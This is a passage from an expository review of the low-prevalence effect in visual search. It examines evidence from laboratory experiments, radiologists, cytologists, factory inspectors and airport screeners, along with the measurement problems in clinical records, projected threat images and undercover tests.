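The difference between the last two rows may be due to how rare the targets were. Cox's rarer targets still appeared in one display in five, while Fleck and Mitroff's appeared in one in 50. People may notice extreme rarity without help, especially if they can easily recognise a target, because they then learn almost as much from each tool they find as they would from feedback. But when dots are hard to classify as blue or purple, people cannot be sure that they have seen fewer blue ones.

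Skill may matter for the same reason. In *Hip fracture or not*, doctors judged whether X-rays showed a broken hip. When fractures were rare, specialists such as radiologists became less likely to report one, but doctors from other fields, including dentists and paediatricians, became more likely to. Perhaps the specialists could tell that fractures had become rare, while the others suspected that they were missing some.

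### Work in which errors surface late or never

Inspectors rarely get the complete and immediate feedback of a laboratory experiment. As Lyu and colleagues point out, anyone who could provide it would not need the inspector. Caruso and colleagues warn that laboratory studies may overstate the low-prevalence effect in inspection work, and the results for single items fit that warning. Inspectors without feedback may even begin to report more harmless things, which would waste effort but not cause more misses. The results from full searches make this less certain, since people in them can miss many more rare targets even without feedback.

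Feedback outside the lab is also often one-sided. An airport screener who stops a harmless bag learns of the mistake within minutes, when someone opens it, but will probably never find out about a knife that got through. Drivers learn at once that they braked for nothing, and Kosovicheva and colleagues suggest that many such false alarms could make them less likely to respond to real hazards. None of these experiments gave people feedback only on their false alarms. If people adjust to the mistakes they hear about, this kind of feedback should make them more reluctant to report a target, perhaps as reluctant as full feedback makes them.

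Feedback on misses alone seems to have a more favourable effect. In the road experiments, misses rose by about ten percentage points with this feedback, less than half the rise with full feedback. But in most inspection work, misses are the last errors to be discovered. A radiologist may learn of a missed cancer years later, after reading thousands of other images, and experiments with feedback after every answer give little indication of the effect of such a late correction.

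## Controlled tests of radiologists, airport screeners and factory inspectors

Most participants in the experiments described so far were students or online volunteers with at most a few hours of practice. Radiologists and airport screeners know their targets far better and have often spent years looking for rare ones. To test whether this experience protects them from the low-prevalence effect, researchers have asked professionals to judge cases at different prevalences. Most of these experiments still found the effect, but an influential early study of radiologists seemed to find none.

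### Radiologists and the ROC curve

In 2003, David Gur and colleagues published an experiment in which 14 readers examined chest X-rays at five prevalences between 2% and 28%. The readers rated their confidence that an image showed a particular abnormality, such as a lung nodule or a pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall). Prevalence had no detectable effect on accuracy, measured by the area under the ROC curve. Reed and colleagues used the same measure when they told radiologists different prevalences.

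Researchers can trace this curve, whose initials stand for "receiver operating characteristic", by making a reader stricter or laxer, using instructions, rewards or prevalence, and measuring the hit rate and false alarm rate each time. Confidence ratings are quicker, as Sterchi and colleagues explain, because each level of confidence can serve as a possible cut-off. Suppose a reader rates 100 abnormal and 100 normal images from 1 (certainly normal) to 5 (certainly abnormal). The researcher first counts only the images rated 5 as reports of an abnormality, then those rated 4 or 5, and so on. A single reading then gives four points on the curve:

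| Ratings counted as "abnormal" | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 only | 50% | 3% |
| 4 or 5 | 70% | 10% |
| 3 to 5 | 85% | 25% |
| 2 to 5 | 95% | 55% |

Joining these points with straight lines, from zero on both rates to 100% on both, gives an area under the curve of 0.87. This is also the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal image has a higher rating than a randomly chosen normal one, counting ties as half.

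The area under the ROC curve stays the same when only the reader's criterion for reporting an abnormality changes, so misses can rise sharply without affecting it. A reader who reports only the images rated 5 misses half of the abnormalities, and one who reports everything rated 3 or higher misses 15%, but both have an area of 0.87. The 2003 result is therefore evidence against a large loss in readers' ability to distinguish abnormal from normal images between 28% and 2% prevalence, but it doesn't show whether they would miss more abnormalities at the lower prevalence.

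The result is evidence against severe early quitting. If the reader in the example quit before seeing the abnormality in a tenth of the abnormal images, and so rated those images like normal ones, the area would fall from 0.87 to about 0.83. A small study might miss a fall that small, but it probably would not miss a much larger fall.

Four years later, in *The Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2007) reexamined the average confidence ratings for nodules, pneumothorax and interstitial disease, which affects the tissue around the air sacs. Ratings rose as prevalence fell (p < 0.01), at a very similar rate for images with and without the abnormality.

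That similarity makes the two results compatible. If a reader adds five points to every rating on a 100-point scale, each abnormal image keeps its place relative to each normal one, so the area under the ROC curve stays the same. But if the reader reports every image rated above 50, they will now also report those they used to rate between 45 and 50, which adds both hits and false alarms.

Gur's readers became more confident that an abnormality was present when abnormalities were rare, whereas low prevalence usually makes people more reluctant to report a target. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) nevertheless describes the change as consistent with a shift in criterion, which is the usual effect of prevalence. If Gur's readers had reported everything above a fixed rating, they would have missed fewer abnormalities at low prevalence.

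Feedback may be part of the explanation. Lyu and colleagues found that people who never learn whether they are right can become more willing to report a target as it becomes rare, and Gur's readers may have done the same if they had no feedback. They may instead have used the rating scale differently. A faint shadow looks more suspicious after 30 clear chests than after a series of obvious nodules, so a reader might give it a higher rating without being any more willing to call the patient back for tests. The reanalysis is good evidence that prevalence affected the readers, but it is weak evidence about their misses because confidence ratings are not decisions about patients.

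A later experiment with radiologists did measure misses, and it also did not find that people missed rarer targets more often. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (2013), Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues asked radiologists and novices to search medical images for three kinds of lesion, over four sessions of 500 trials each. In each session, prevalence ranged from 2% for the rarest lesion to 40% for the most common. The novices missed similar shares of all three, while the radiologists missed a larger share of the most common one.

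This conflicts with the experiments in which students missed the rarer of two targets more often. Perhaps the common lesion was harder for radiologists to recognise, or they thought it less serious and gave it less attention. The rarest lesion also appeared only about ten times per session, so each person's miss rate for it was imprecise. Training did affect how much people improved with practice. The novices discriminated better in later sessions, mainly because they made fewer false alarms, while the radiologists performed about equally well throughout. Practice had taught the novices what normal images look like, which radiologists already know.

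### Cytologists and new airport screeners

Cytologists who screen for cervical cancer look for abnormal cells on slides where nearly all the cells are healthy. In 2011, Karla Evans, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported tests of two groups of cytologists, one in Boston and one in South Wales. Both groups judged photographs of cells. Half the photographs showed an abnormality in one condition, and only 2% or 5% did in the other. Those in Boston used a four-point scale running from normal to abnormal, and those in South Wales also marked where the abnormality was.

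Both groups missed a much larger share of abnormal cells when these were rare. The table compares them with the young adults in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment who searched for tools at 50% and 2% prevalence and could not correct their answers. The last column gives the rise in the criterion, c, that would explain the additional misses if discriminability stayed the same.

| Group | Misses at 50% prevalence | Misses at low prevalence | Implied rise in c |
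|---|---|---|---|
| Cytologists, Boston | 17% | 30% | 0.43 |
| Cytologists, South Wales | 27% | 42% | 0.41 |
| Young adults searching for tools | 10% | 31% | 0.79 |

The two groups of cytologists judged different photographs, so the higher miss rates in South Wales do not mean that the cytologists there were less skilled. The increases in miss rate are easier to compare and are nearly identical.

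Training did not remove the effect, but it may have weakened it. By this rough measure, the cytologists changed their criterion about half as much as the untrained searchers. The cytologists missed more targets even at 50% prevalence, which suggests that their evidence was weaker. The best criterion moves further when evidence is weak, so their task probably didn't require a smaller change. They may well have learned to treat a missed cancer as much worse than a false alarm, but that alone would make them more willing to report a target at both prevalences and would not shrink the difference. Perhaps they expected few abnormal cells in either condition out of habit. The comparison can't show whether training weakened the effect, because photographs of cells and pictures of tools differ in too many other ways.

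Cytologists will probably be looking for even rarer targets in future. Evans and the other researchers pointed out that vaccination against human papillomavirus, which causes most cervical cancer, should make serious abnormalities less common among the women screened. That is good for the women, but cytologists may find a smaller share of the abnormalities that remain.

Wolfe and three other researchers ran a similar test at the TSA and published it in 2013. As part of the final evaluation of their training, 125 new officers searched simulated X-ray images of bags. In the first three blocks, at most 5% of the bags contained a threat and the officers received no feedback. In the fourth block, half of the bags contained a threat, and the officers learned after each answer whether they were right. The officers found a larger share of the threats in the fourth block.

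*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* is among the papers that still cite this experiment as evidence that trained screeners are susceptible. That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of prevalence, because feedback changed along with it. The officers had also searched three blocks of bags before threats became common, so practice may have helped them. The experiment is a fair test of whether a training course removes the effect, but the officers were beginners, and a screener with ten years at a checkpoint could behave differently.

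### Factory inspection

In 1968, 37 years before the luggage experiment that made visual search researchers take notice of prevalence, the industrial psychologist D. H. Harris published an experiment on how the defect rate, the factory's term for prevalence, affects inspection accuracy. Accuracy fell as defects became rarer. According to See, Drury and colleagues, in *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, researchers studied inspection throughout the 20th century, and people still do much of the work that machines might have been expected to take over.

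The problems with d′ also appeared in some of this early work. Embrey (1976) tested signal detection theory on people who inspected photographs of nuclear particles, and found that it fitted their decisions if its two curves had unequal widths. Sterchi and colleagues reached the same conclusion about X-ray images of baggage more than 40 years later. Embrey also proposed a two-stage decision model for inspecting photographic film. Two further laboratory experiments varied the probability of a defect within and between sessions.

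Many factories inspect only a sample from each batch and then accept or reject the whole batch, a practice with no close parallel in hospitals. Engineers choose the sample size using an operating characteristic curve (different from the ROC curve), which gives the probability of accepting a batch at each possible defect rate. Drury's *Integrating Human Factors Models into Statistical Quality Control* (1978) explains that engineers had learned to allow for inspectors' mistakes, but usually assumed that inspectors made them at a constant rate. Many studies had shown instead that the rates of both errors, passing a defective item and rejecting a good one, changed systematically with the quality of the incoming goods.

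Suppose an inspector in a hypothetical factory checks 200 items from a large batch, and the factory accepts the batch if the inspector reports no more than two defects. If 2% of the items are defective and the inspector never rejects a good one, the factory would accept 24% of such batches when the inspector finds every defect, 30% when the inspector misses one in ten, and 57% when the inspector misses four in ten. An engineer who measured the miss rate with a test set full of defects might expect to stop most of these batches, because inspectors can miss fewer defects in such a test than they do when defects are rare.

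#### Inspecting the same goods again

When one inspection misses too many defects, factories often order another. Each round removes some defects, so the next inspector faces a lower defect rate. As a result, inspectors detect defects less well at each successive stage, which *Pairing human and machine vision in industrial inspection tasks* (1993) calls the "fault rate effect".

Inspectors could miss a larger share of defects at later stages because the defects are rarer, but also because those that survive an inspection tend to be the hard ones. The table shows what happens to 500 defects in a batch of 10,000 parts, with a different assumption about the inspectors in each column. In the first, they miss 30% of the defects at every stage. In the second, their miss rate starts at 30% and rises by 14 percentage points for each tenfold fall in the defect rate, roughly as in the luggage experiment.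 In the third, rarity has no effect, but inspectors miss 10% of the easy half of the defects and 50% of the hard half.

| Defects remaining after | Constant miss rate | Misses rise with rarity | Easy and hard defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| First inspection | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Second inspection | 45 | 56 | 65 |
| Third inspection | 14 | 24 | 32 |

In this example, difficulty alone reduces the benefit of reinspection more than rarity does. At the second stage, the inspectors miss 43% of the remaining defects, although their skill and willingness to reject parts have not changed. A drop in detection from one stage to the next is therefore poor evidence for the low-prevalence effect. Experimenters who set the defect rate can avoid this problem by using the same defects at every rate.

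The same paper discusses combining inspectors with machine vision, where the arrangement again determines how rare the inspector's targets are. If a machine removes the defects it recognises and a person checks everything else, the person's targets become rarer and probably harder to find. If the person checks only the parts the machine flags, defects become more common but may still be rare. For example, if one part in 1,000 is defective and the machine flags 90% of defective parts and 10% of good ones, fewer than 1% of the flagged parts are defective.

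Sandia National Laboratories' *Characterizing Human Performance* warns that security analysts develop a bias towards "no threat" when most alarms are false. If real attacks are the only true alarms, an analyst may never see a true alarm. Sandia's researchers had observed the bias in the laboratory, but they note that few people have studied it in applied settings outside the TSA.

Feedback seems to have worked better in factories than in laboratory search experiments, where it tends to strengthen the low-prevalence effect. In a 1973 study of industrial inspection, Drury and Addison found that inspectors missed fewer faults when they heard about their mistakes sooner. The kind of feedback may explain the difference. In a factory, a second examiner who rechecks goods that have already passed will find only the defects that the first inspector missed, and feedback on misses alone was the less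 harmful kind in Kosovicheva and colleagues' road experiments.

### How much a test can establish

In a controlled test, the researcher can change prevalence and keep everything else the same. If cytologists judge comparable photographs at high and low prevalence and miss a larger share of the abnormal cells when these are rare, rarity is the likely cause. Clinic records are weaker evidence, since a clinic with less disease may also have younger patients, milder cases or busier staff. The test of airport screeners changed feedback as well as prevalence, so its results are harder to attribute to prevalence alone.

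Professionals in a test know that nobody will be harmed if they miss something. They may take less care than at work, or more if they think someone is judging their competence, as the new airport screeners had good reason to think. Their miss rates may therefore differ from those at work. The test could still accurately measure how far low prevalence shifts their criterion. Payoffs and prevalence affect the best criterion independently, so changing the consequences of a miss should shift it by the same amount at high and low prevalence. This reasoning holds only if people treat payoffs and prevalence separately, as the theory assumes, and only if the test doesn't change how long they search.

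Habits from work can also distort the comparison. A radiologist used to screening healthy women will not immediately believe that half of the images in a test are abnormal. If professionals adapt more slowly than the people Wolfe and Van Wert tested, who lacked long experience of the task, they will spend part of the high-prevalence condition searching as they do at work, and a short test will understate the effect.

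The number of cases required is the hardest limit to overcome. The lowest prevalence in the tests of radiologists and cytologists was 2%. Evans and colleagues had six radiologists each read 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, in a laboratory session that took about three hours. At that pace, each radiologist would need about 500 hours to read a set with 50 cancers at 0.3% prevalence. Wolfe adds that radiologists are scarce and busy, and that the $10 an hour students accept does not attract them.

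Researchers also cannot solve the problem by moving the high-prevalence condition into the clinic. Evans and colleagues point out that if they added enough cancers to a screening service to raise prevalence to even 10%, its radiologists would know at once that something was wrong. In practice, researchers therefore have to compare low prevalence during real work with high prevalence in what participants know is a test.

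## Known cases planted in real work, and records of real work

To measure how many cancers radiologists miss at work, Evans and colleagues hid 100 old mammograms, half of them with cancer, among the new ones at a large teaching hospital. Fourteen breast radiologists read them during ordinary screening, where about one case in 100 had cancer. Six of the fourteen later read all 100 in a laboratory. The fourteen missed 30% of these cancers in the clinic, while the six missed 12% in the laboratory.

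### Cancers hidden in a hospital's screening

Each hidden case had a fictitious name, date of birth and record number. Over nine months, Evans and colleagues added the cases to a queue that the radiologists read in batches, hours or days after the women's appointments. Each case appeared in the queue once, so only one radiologist read it. Each radiologist read seven or eight hidden cases. The researchers revealed that a case was planted only if the radiologist tried to file a final report of an abnormality. None of the radiologists reported recognising a hidden case.

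Screening had already found some of the 50 cancers. The others were visible in hindsight on mammograms that a radiologist had passed as normal a year or two before a later screening found them. The 50 normal cases had stayed free of cancer for at least two years.

The hidden cases raised prevalence in the queue from about 0.3% to about 1%. At those rates, the queue would have included roughly 7,000 real patients, about 20 of them with cancer, so most of the cancers in the queue were planted. Evans and colleagues considered the rise too small to matter. But if the miss rate rises with rarity as it did in the 2005 luggage experiment, it would be about seven percentage points higher in ordinary screening than in the study.

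The first two rows of the table show the published error rates, and the formulas for d′ and c give the other two.

| | Clinic, about 1% prevalence | Laboratory, 50% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | 30% | 12% |
| False alarms | 20% | 27% |
| Discriminability (d′) | 1.37 | 1.79 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.16 | −0.28 |

In the clinic, the radiologists demanded more evidence before recalling a woman for further tests, as the theory predicts, but they also seem to have been worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue (a lower d′). The stricter criterion alone would have led them to miss about 23% of the cancers and raise false alarms for about 15% of the healthy women. The lower d′ accounts for the other seven percentage points of misses and explains why false alarms fell so little.

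The criterion shift is better supported than the fall in d′. Both estimates are imprecise because the clinic figures rest on one reading of each case. Even if every reading is treated as independent, the margin of error is about 0.3 for the change in c and 0.6 for the change in d′, so the 0.42 fall in d′ could be due to chance. If the fall is real, unequal curves probably did not cause it, because they tend to inflate d′ when people become more cautious. Early quitting or interruptions during the working day could explain it.

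The radiologists' criterion rose by 0.44 when prevalence fell from 50% to 1%, much less than the change in prevalence alone would justify. For an observer with a d′ of 1.79 and constant payoffs, the best criterion rises by about 2.6. The radiologists' criterion in the clinic would be the best one if a miss were about 80 times as bad as a false alarm, and their criterion in the laboratory if a miss were less than twice as bad. Perhaps they took misses much more seriously when the patients were real, which would have partly offset the effect of low prevalence. They may also have carried habits from the clinic into the laboratory and adjusted only partly to the new prevalence.

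#### What else differed between clinic and laboratory

Evans and colleagues acknowledge that more than prevalence changed between the two settings. They argue that any other explanation would have to account for radiologists missing more cancers when they believe they are doing their real job, even though motivation should make them miss fewer.

But other differences could also fit that description. A needless recall in the clinic frightens a woman and takes up a colleague's time. It has no such consequences in a laboratory, so the radiologists had reason to recall more freely there at any prevalence. They may also have had more time in the laboratory. They spent just under two minutes on each case there, but Evans and colleagues give no reading times for the clinic. People may also look harder when they know that a researcher will mark their answers.

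Differences between readers are a less likely cause. The six radiologists in the laboratory had also made 41% of the clinic readings. When Evans and colleagues restricted the clinic results to those six, the pattern was the same, although the comparison then rested on few cases. The pattern did not depend on memory either. The laboratory session took place nine months after the last hidden case, and removing the cases that a radiologist had already seen in the clinic did not change it.

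The 15 cancers that the radiologists had missed in the clinic were also visible. All six laboratory readers found seven of them, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

A better comparison might test radiologists during real work at both low and high prevalence. Evans and colleagues suggest hiding some cases in screening and others at the next stage, where radiologists examine women whose screening mammograms looked suspicious and cancer is much more common. The radiologists' tools and the purpose of the examination would still differ between the two stages.

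### When radiologists did better in the clinic

An earlier comparison had the opposite result. David Gur, who led the 2003 chest X-ray experiment, and colleagues asked nine experienced radiologists to read mammograms in a laboratory for *The "laboratory" effect* (2008). Each radiologist reread a set from their own past clinical work, mixed with a common set that none of the nine had read before. Both sets contained more cancers than ordinary screening does. The radiologists had performed better in the clinic than in the laboratory (p = 0.035), and their clinical results had also varied less from one radiologist to another.

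Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) report in *Screening Mammography* that the radiologists had found a larger share of the cancers in the clinic than they did in the laboratory. If rarity were the only difference, they should have missed fewer in the laboratory, because cancers were more common there. The paper adds that software for marking suspicious areas was available only at the clinical reading. Radiologists may also have taken less care in the laboratory because no patient depended on their answers.

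The way researchers select old cases can produce a difference between detection rates in the clinic and the laboratory, even if the setting has no effect. Suppose a radiologist finds 90% of easy cancers and 50% of hard ones in both settings. In the clinic, the radiologist reads cases with 50 easy and 50 hard cancers and finds 70 of the 100. The table shows the results when the radiologist rereads different selections of these cases without remembering the first reading.

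| Cancers selected for rereading | Hit rate in the clinic | Expected hit rate on rereading |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 70% | 70% |
| Only those found in the clinic | 100% | 76% |
| Equal numbers found and missed | 50% | 66% |

The second selection makes the clinic look better and the third makes the laboratory look better, although the radiologist's ability and criterion are the same in both. Cancers may have been found or missed in the clinic by chance, so the results on rereading move back towards the average. This regression to the mean can affect any comparison that selects cases by the outcome of the clinical reading. Evans and colleagues avoided it by choosing their 100 cases before any of the readings they compared.

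Scoring clinical decisions can add to the problem, because a hospital cannot count a missed cancer that nobody has noticed. Suppose a radiologist finds 70 of 100 cancers, other doctors catch ten of the 30 missed, and the other 20 stay hidden. The hospital's records then show 70 hits among 80 known cancers, a hit rate of 88% instead of 70%. In a laboratory test, the researcher knows which cases contain cancer and counts every miss.

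Clinical records can also count a missed cancer as a hit. They often lack a separate assessment of each breast, as Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017) note in *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set*. A radiologist who recalls a woman because of a harmless shadow in one breast can therefore get credit for finding a cancer they overlooked in the other.

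#### Selecting misses on purpose

Soh and colleagues selected cases much as in the last row of the table. They gave each of ten expert readers in New South Wales 200 mammograms that the reader had reported on in the previous five years. Each set was meant to include ten cancers the reader had found, ten the reader had missed but colleagues had caught, and mammograms of 180 healthy women, of whom the reader had needlessly recalled 20 and correctly passed 160. Five of the readers had missed too few cancers to supply the intended ten.

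This mix fixed the clinical hit rate at 50%, or somewhat higher for readers with fewer misses. Readers' overall scores tended to rise when they reread the cases. Soh and colleagues attribute at least part of the rise to a higher hit rate, although the change in hit rates was not statistically reliable. They suggest that readers may have been stricter in the clinic because Australian standards limit recalls to 10% of women at a first screening and 5% at later ones. But if readers had relaxed their criterion for the test, they should also have made more false alarms, and the number of false alarms changed little. Regression to the mean would raise the hit rate even if readers kept the same criterion.

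Results from five other expert readers also point to selection. They read one of the sets for which the researchers had chosen the cancers so that half were ones the original reader had missed in the clinic. The five read it twice, both times in the laboratory, and their median hit rate was 70% each time.

Soh and colleagues conclude that test sets can describe clinical reading reasonably well for a group of readers. Agreement between clinical and test ratings, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.72 to 0.73 when readers could see a woman's earlier mammograms and 0.69 when they could not. W is about 0.5 for two unrelated sets of ratings, so 0.72 is only modest agreement, equivalent to a rank correlation of about 0.44. However, the five readers who read the same set twice in the laboratory reached only 0.77, or a correlation of about 0.54, so much of the disagreement would have occurred without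 any change of setting.

#### Ranking radiologists by their test scores

A test that overstates everyone's hit rate could still show who needs training if radiologists who do well on it also do well at work. Miglioretti and colleagues checked this by comparing the test scores of 83 US radiologists with their clinical records. Each radiologist read a set of about 110 mammograms, and 48 of them read a second set two years later.

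The rankings were only weakly correlated. Across all the test sets, the correlation was 0.15 for hit rates and 0.14 for the share of healthy women correctly cleared, and neither was reliably above zero. The highest correlation was 0.46, for hit rates on sets that contained only 15 cancers, many of them hard to see. On sets with 30 cancers, the correlations were close to zero.

This may mean that a test predicts real work better when its targets are rarer, but the evidence is weak. The sets with fewer cancers still had a prevalence of 14%, against 28% in the others, and few radiologists took each set. The clinical hit rates were also imprecise, because they were based on an average of only 26 cancers per radiologist in the main comparison. With that few cancers, a radiologist who finds 87% in the long run could easily score 13 points higher or lower by chance. This noise would weaken the correlation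 between clinical hit rates and even a perfect test.

Selection affected these sets as well. In ordinary practice, the radiologists correctly cleared 91% of healthy women on average. But radiologists had cleared only 47 to 62% of the healthy women in the test sets, depending on the set, when those women first came to the clinic. On the test, the radiologists cleared 62 to 69% of them. The sets evidently contained many women whose mammograms had caused false alarms, so some improvement on rereading was to be expected.

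### Time on task in a million screenings

Hospital records can include thousands of cancers, far more than researchers could plant among a clinic's cases. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, used such records to test whether people who screen mammograms miss more cancers as a session goes on. Psychologists have observed this decline in detection over time, called the vigilance decrement, in many laboratory experiments.

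In England, two readers examine each woman's mammograms. If both work through a batch in the same order, both may be least alert when they reach the last women. The researchers therefore had a computer randomly choose, for each batch, whether the second reader worked in the same order as the first or in reverse. Reversing the order should keep at least one reader fresh for every woman.

The trial covered 1.19 million women, 46 screening centres and 360 readers. Cancer was found in 0.88% of women when the two readers went through a batch in opposite orders and in 0.87% when they used the same order, a difference well within chance. Detection does not seem to have declined over a batch, so the change of order had no decline to correct. The odds that the first reader would find a cancer were almost the same for the 40th woman in a batch as for the first (odds ratio 0.99, 95% confidence interval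 0.93 to 1.05).

The readers recalled fewer women as they worked through a batch. A single reader's recall rate fell from 6.4% for the first woman to 4.6% for the 40th, mostly because of fewer false alarms. This resembles what happens when people discover that targets are rare, and a batch is about as long as the run of trials over which Wolfe and Van Wert's searchers judged prevalence. But the readers already knew that cancer was rare, and the rate may also have fallen because they grew more familiar with how normal images looked that day.

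Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) published a second analysis of the trial, *Fatigue and Vigilance in Medical Experts Detecting Breast Cancer*. They followed readers through up to 200 women without a break of 20 minutes or more, and also counted 2,046 cancers found within three years of a screening that had missed them. Over the run, the average time per woman fell from 74 to 55 seconds and the recall rate fell from 4.7% to 3.2%. The hit rate did not change reliably. Recall rates partly recovered after a short break and were highest after a night away from work. The fall also appeared when readers took the women in reverse order, so it was not due to differences between the women at the start and end of a list.

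Taylor-Phillips and colleagues explain these results with the two-threshold model, in which readers gradually require more evidence and stop searching sooner. A stricter criterion should lower the hit rate, but perhaps only slightly. Suppose a reader finds 80% of cancers and becomes strict enough to reduce the false alarm rate from 4.7% to 3.5%, about the change over a long session at the start of a working day. If d′ stays the same, the hit rate falls to 76%.

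The hypothetical reader's loss of four points is a relative fall of 5%, which is compatible with the 2024 data. Over 200 women, the estimated trend compounds to a fall of about 8% in the rate of cancers found, with a confidence interval from a 21% fall to a 3% rise. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*, analysed 2.9 million readings from Norwegian screening and did find a decline. According to Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, the rate of cancers found fell by 5% over the first 100 women in a batch, and the rate of false alarms fell by 19%. The two countries' results therefore conflict less than they first appear to.

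The English trial makes it less likely that the American radiologists in the study by Evans and colleagues missed more cancers at work because long sessions tired them. If fatigue were the cause, the English readers should also have shown a clear decline, unless their working conditions protected them. They could choose when to rest and how long to look at each image, which participants in most vigilance experiments cannot. The trial does not test the low-prevalence effect itself, because cancer was rare throughout.

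### Weapons projected into passengers' bags

Airports plant targets in real baggage screening every day. Threat image projection software selects a picture of a weapon from a library, sets its position and angle, and merges it with the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. To look real, the weapon needs the right colour and brightness for its material and for whatever it overlaps. Many countries require airports to use the system. Under European Union rules, screeners at many airports who need retraining because of a low hit rate must also pass an image test before they return to work.

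Screeners find most of the projected weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues report an average hit rate of 88% at one European airport, and cite earlier figures of about 80% and 90%. Screeners tested by Sterchi and colleagues found only 70% of threats, although half of the bags contained one. Under the low-prevalence effect, the hit rate should have been higher in the test than at the airport, but the two sets of threats probably differed in difficulty.

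Some projected threats are also easy to recognise as fakes. In the study by Riz à Porta and colleagues, 51 screeners rated 600 projected images from their own airport and judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene. In some, a weapon seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, a gun lay on top of a small purse, an implausible hiding place. These problems affected 65% of the images with the weapon among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with it in a bag.

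If screeners found every unrealistic threat, an overall hit rate of 88% would mean that they found 82% of the realistic ones and missed 18%, rather than 12%. This is an extreme assumption, since screeners may overlook a weapon that they would call unrealistic once someone pointed it out. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the system still serves its purpose, but warn that screeners might start to look for signs of projection instead of weapons.

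The hit rate is also measured at the prevalence that the system creates, which was one bag in 50 in Hofer and Schwaninger's study. As long as screeners cannot tell projected guns from real ones, they should be about as likely to find a real gun as a projected one that is equally hard to see. But weapons of a kind missing from the image library remain as rare as before. In laboratory searches for several targets, people missed the rarer ones more often even when targets were common overall, so a high hit rate on projected guns is weak evidence that screeners would find an unfamiliar type of bomb.

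#### Gaps in the American records

Records of projected threats are incomplete. Grover (2016) described the TSA's use of them in *Aviation Security*, testimony to the US Senate for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies. Managers checked each screener's results monthly and assigned extra training to anyone who scored below a target, which the TSA keeps secret. But nearly 14% of airports reported no results in fiscal year 2013. In 2014, all of the largest airports reported some results, while almost 19% of the smallest still reported none.

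Part of the gap arose because the software did not work with new X-ray machines, and the TSA switched projection off on them for an extended period between 2009 and 2012. Screeners using those machines suddenly saw far fewer threats, which could have allowed a study of prevalence at working checkpoints. But without projection, the TSA also stopped routinely measuring hits, so the records cannot be used to tell whether screeners began to miss more real weapons.

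Where the system does run, it can help test other influences on screeners. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a study at an international airport in which one group screened for 20 minutes at a time, as usual, and the other for up to an hour, with breaks when they wished. The two groups found similar shares of the projected threats. Performance declined somewhat over time when bags arrived quickly, but the study had only 22 screeners.

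### Undercover tests at US airports

Undercover testers carry real objects through a checkpoint, so their tests avoid the visual flaws of projected weapons. The tests also cover the rest of the screening process, so a failed test is not always a failure of visual search. A screener may see a suspicious shape but search the wrong pocket of a bag, or a body scanner may fail to detect an object under a passenger's clothes.

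Published failure rates are very high. Good Morning America cites a 2015 ABC News report that undercover Department of Homeland Security teams got weapons or explosive materials past TSA screening in 95% of attempts. Results were better in another round two years later, though lawmakers still called them poor. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite a 2017 CBS News report of an operation in which screeners missed more than 70% of mock knives, guns and explosives.

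These figures are far worse than the 12% of projected threats that screeners missed at the European airport, but it is unclear how much of the difference is due to rarity. The testers' objects may have been better hidden than the computer's images. According to Grover, the department's tests raised concerns about the body scanners and their software as well as the screeners. Some of the TSA's own undercover teams base their tests on current intelligence about threats and vary them between airports, so even their results are hard to compare with one another.

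Who runs the tests also seems to affect the results. In a separate TSA programme, local staff arranged for people to carry knives, guns and simulated bombs through checkpoints. In fiscal year 2015, the TSA hired a contractor to repeat the tests at 40 airports, and at most of them screeners did worse than in the local tests. The TSA concluded that its own figures were unreliable and probably too favourable. At the time of Grover's testimony, it was still looking for the cause. Screeners may have recognised local testers or heard that a test was coming, and so expected a threat when they searched.

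The TSA later began to move this programme to its Inspection office, which ran separate undercover tests. Defense Daily, a trade publication, reported that in 2019 GAO found that the office's results were of good quality but that the local programme could not ensure the quality of its results.

Outsiders can check little of this, because the government treats most of the results as secret. GAO left them out of the public version of a report it issued to officials in August 2017. The press figures give failure rates without the details needed to interpret them, such as how well the testers hid each object and at which stage screening failed. They also lack a false alarm rate, so nobody can calculate d′ or c from them. To measure the effect of rarity, the TSA would also have to test the same screeners with equally well-hidden objects when threats are common, and compare only the misses at the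 X-ray machine.

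## Trials of ways to reduce misses

In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues published seven experiments in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, and most of the remedies they tried failed. According to Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, forcing people to search for longer did not reduce misses in a difficult task, and two people searching the same images did no better than the better searcher alone.

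*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* nevertheless lists the 2007 paper among the evidence that pairs help. Both descriptions can be true. Suppose one person misses 30% of targets and another misses 40%. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss 12% of the targets. But if the second person misses everything the first does, the pair still misses 30%, which is better than their average of 35% but no better than the first person alone. People tend to miss the same targets, so a second searcher helps less than if their misses were unrelated. A 2021 experiment by Kunar and others found a clearer benefit, with significantly fewer misses when two people read each mammogram.

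*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes several other attempts to make people search more thoroughly, none of which reduced the effect. In two studies, an eye tracker showed people which parts of a display they had not yet looked at, but they searched no more thoroughly and the effect stayed the same size. Showing the items in two halves, one after the other, did not help either. Filming people as they searched made them find more targets overall, but did not shrink the difference between rare and common ones.

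Wolfe and colleagues had more success when they made targets more common. People found a rare tool more often if another kind of tool appeared frequently, but the frequent target had to belong to the same category. Including a water bottle in 44% of the images did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1% of them.

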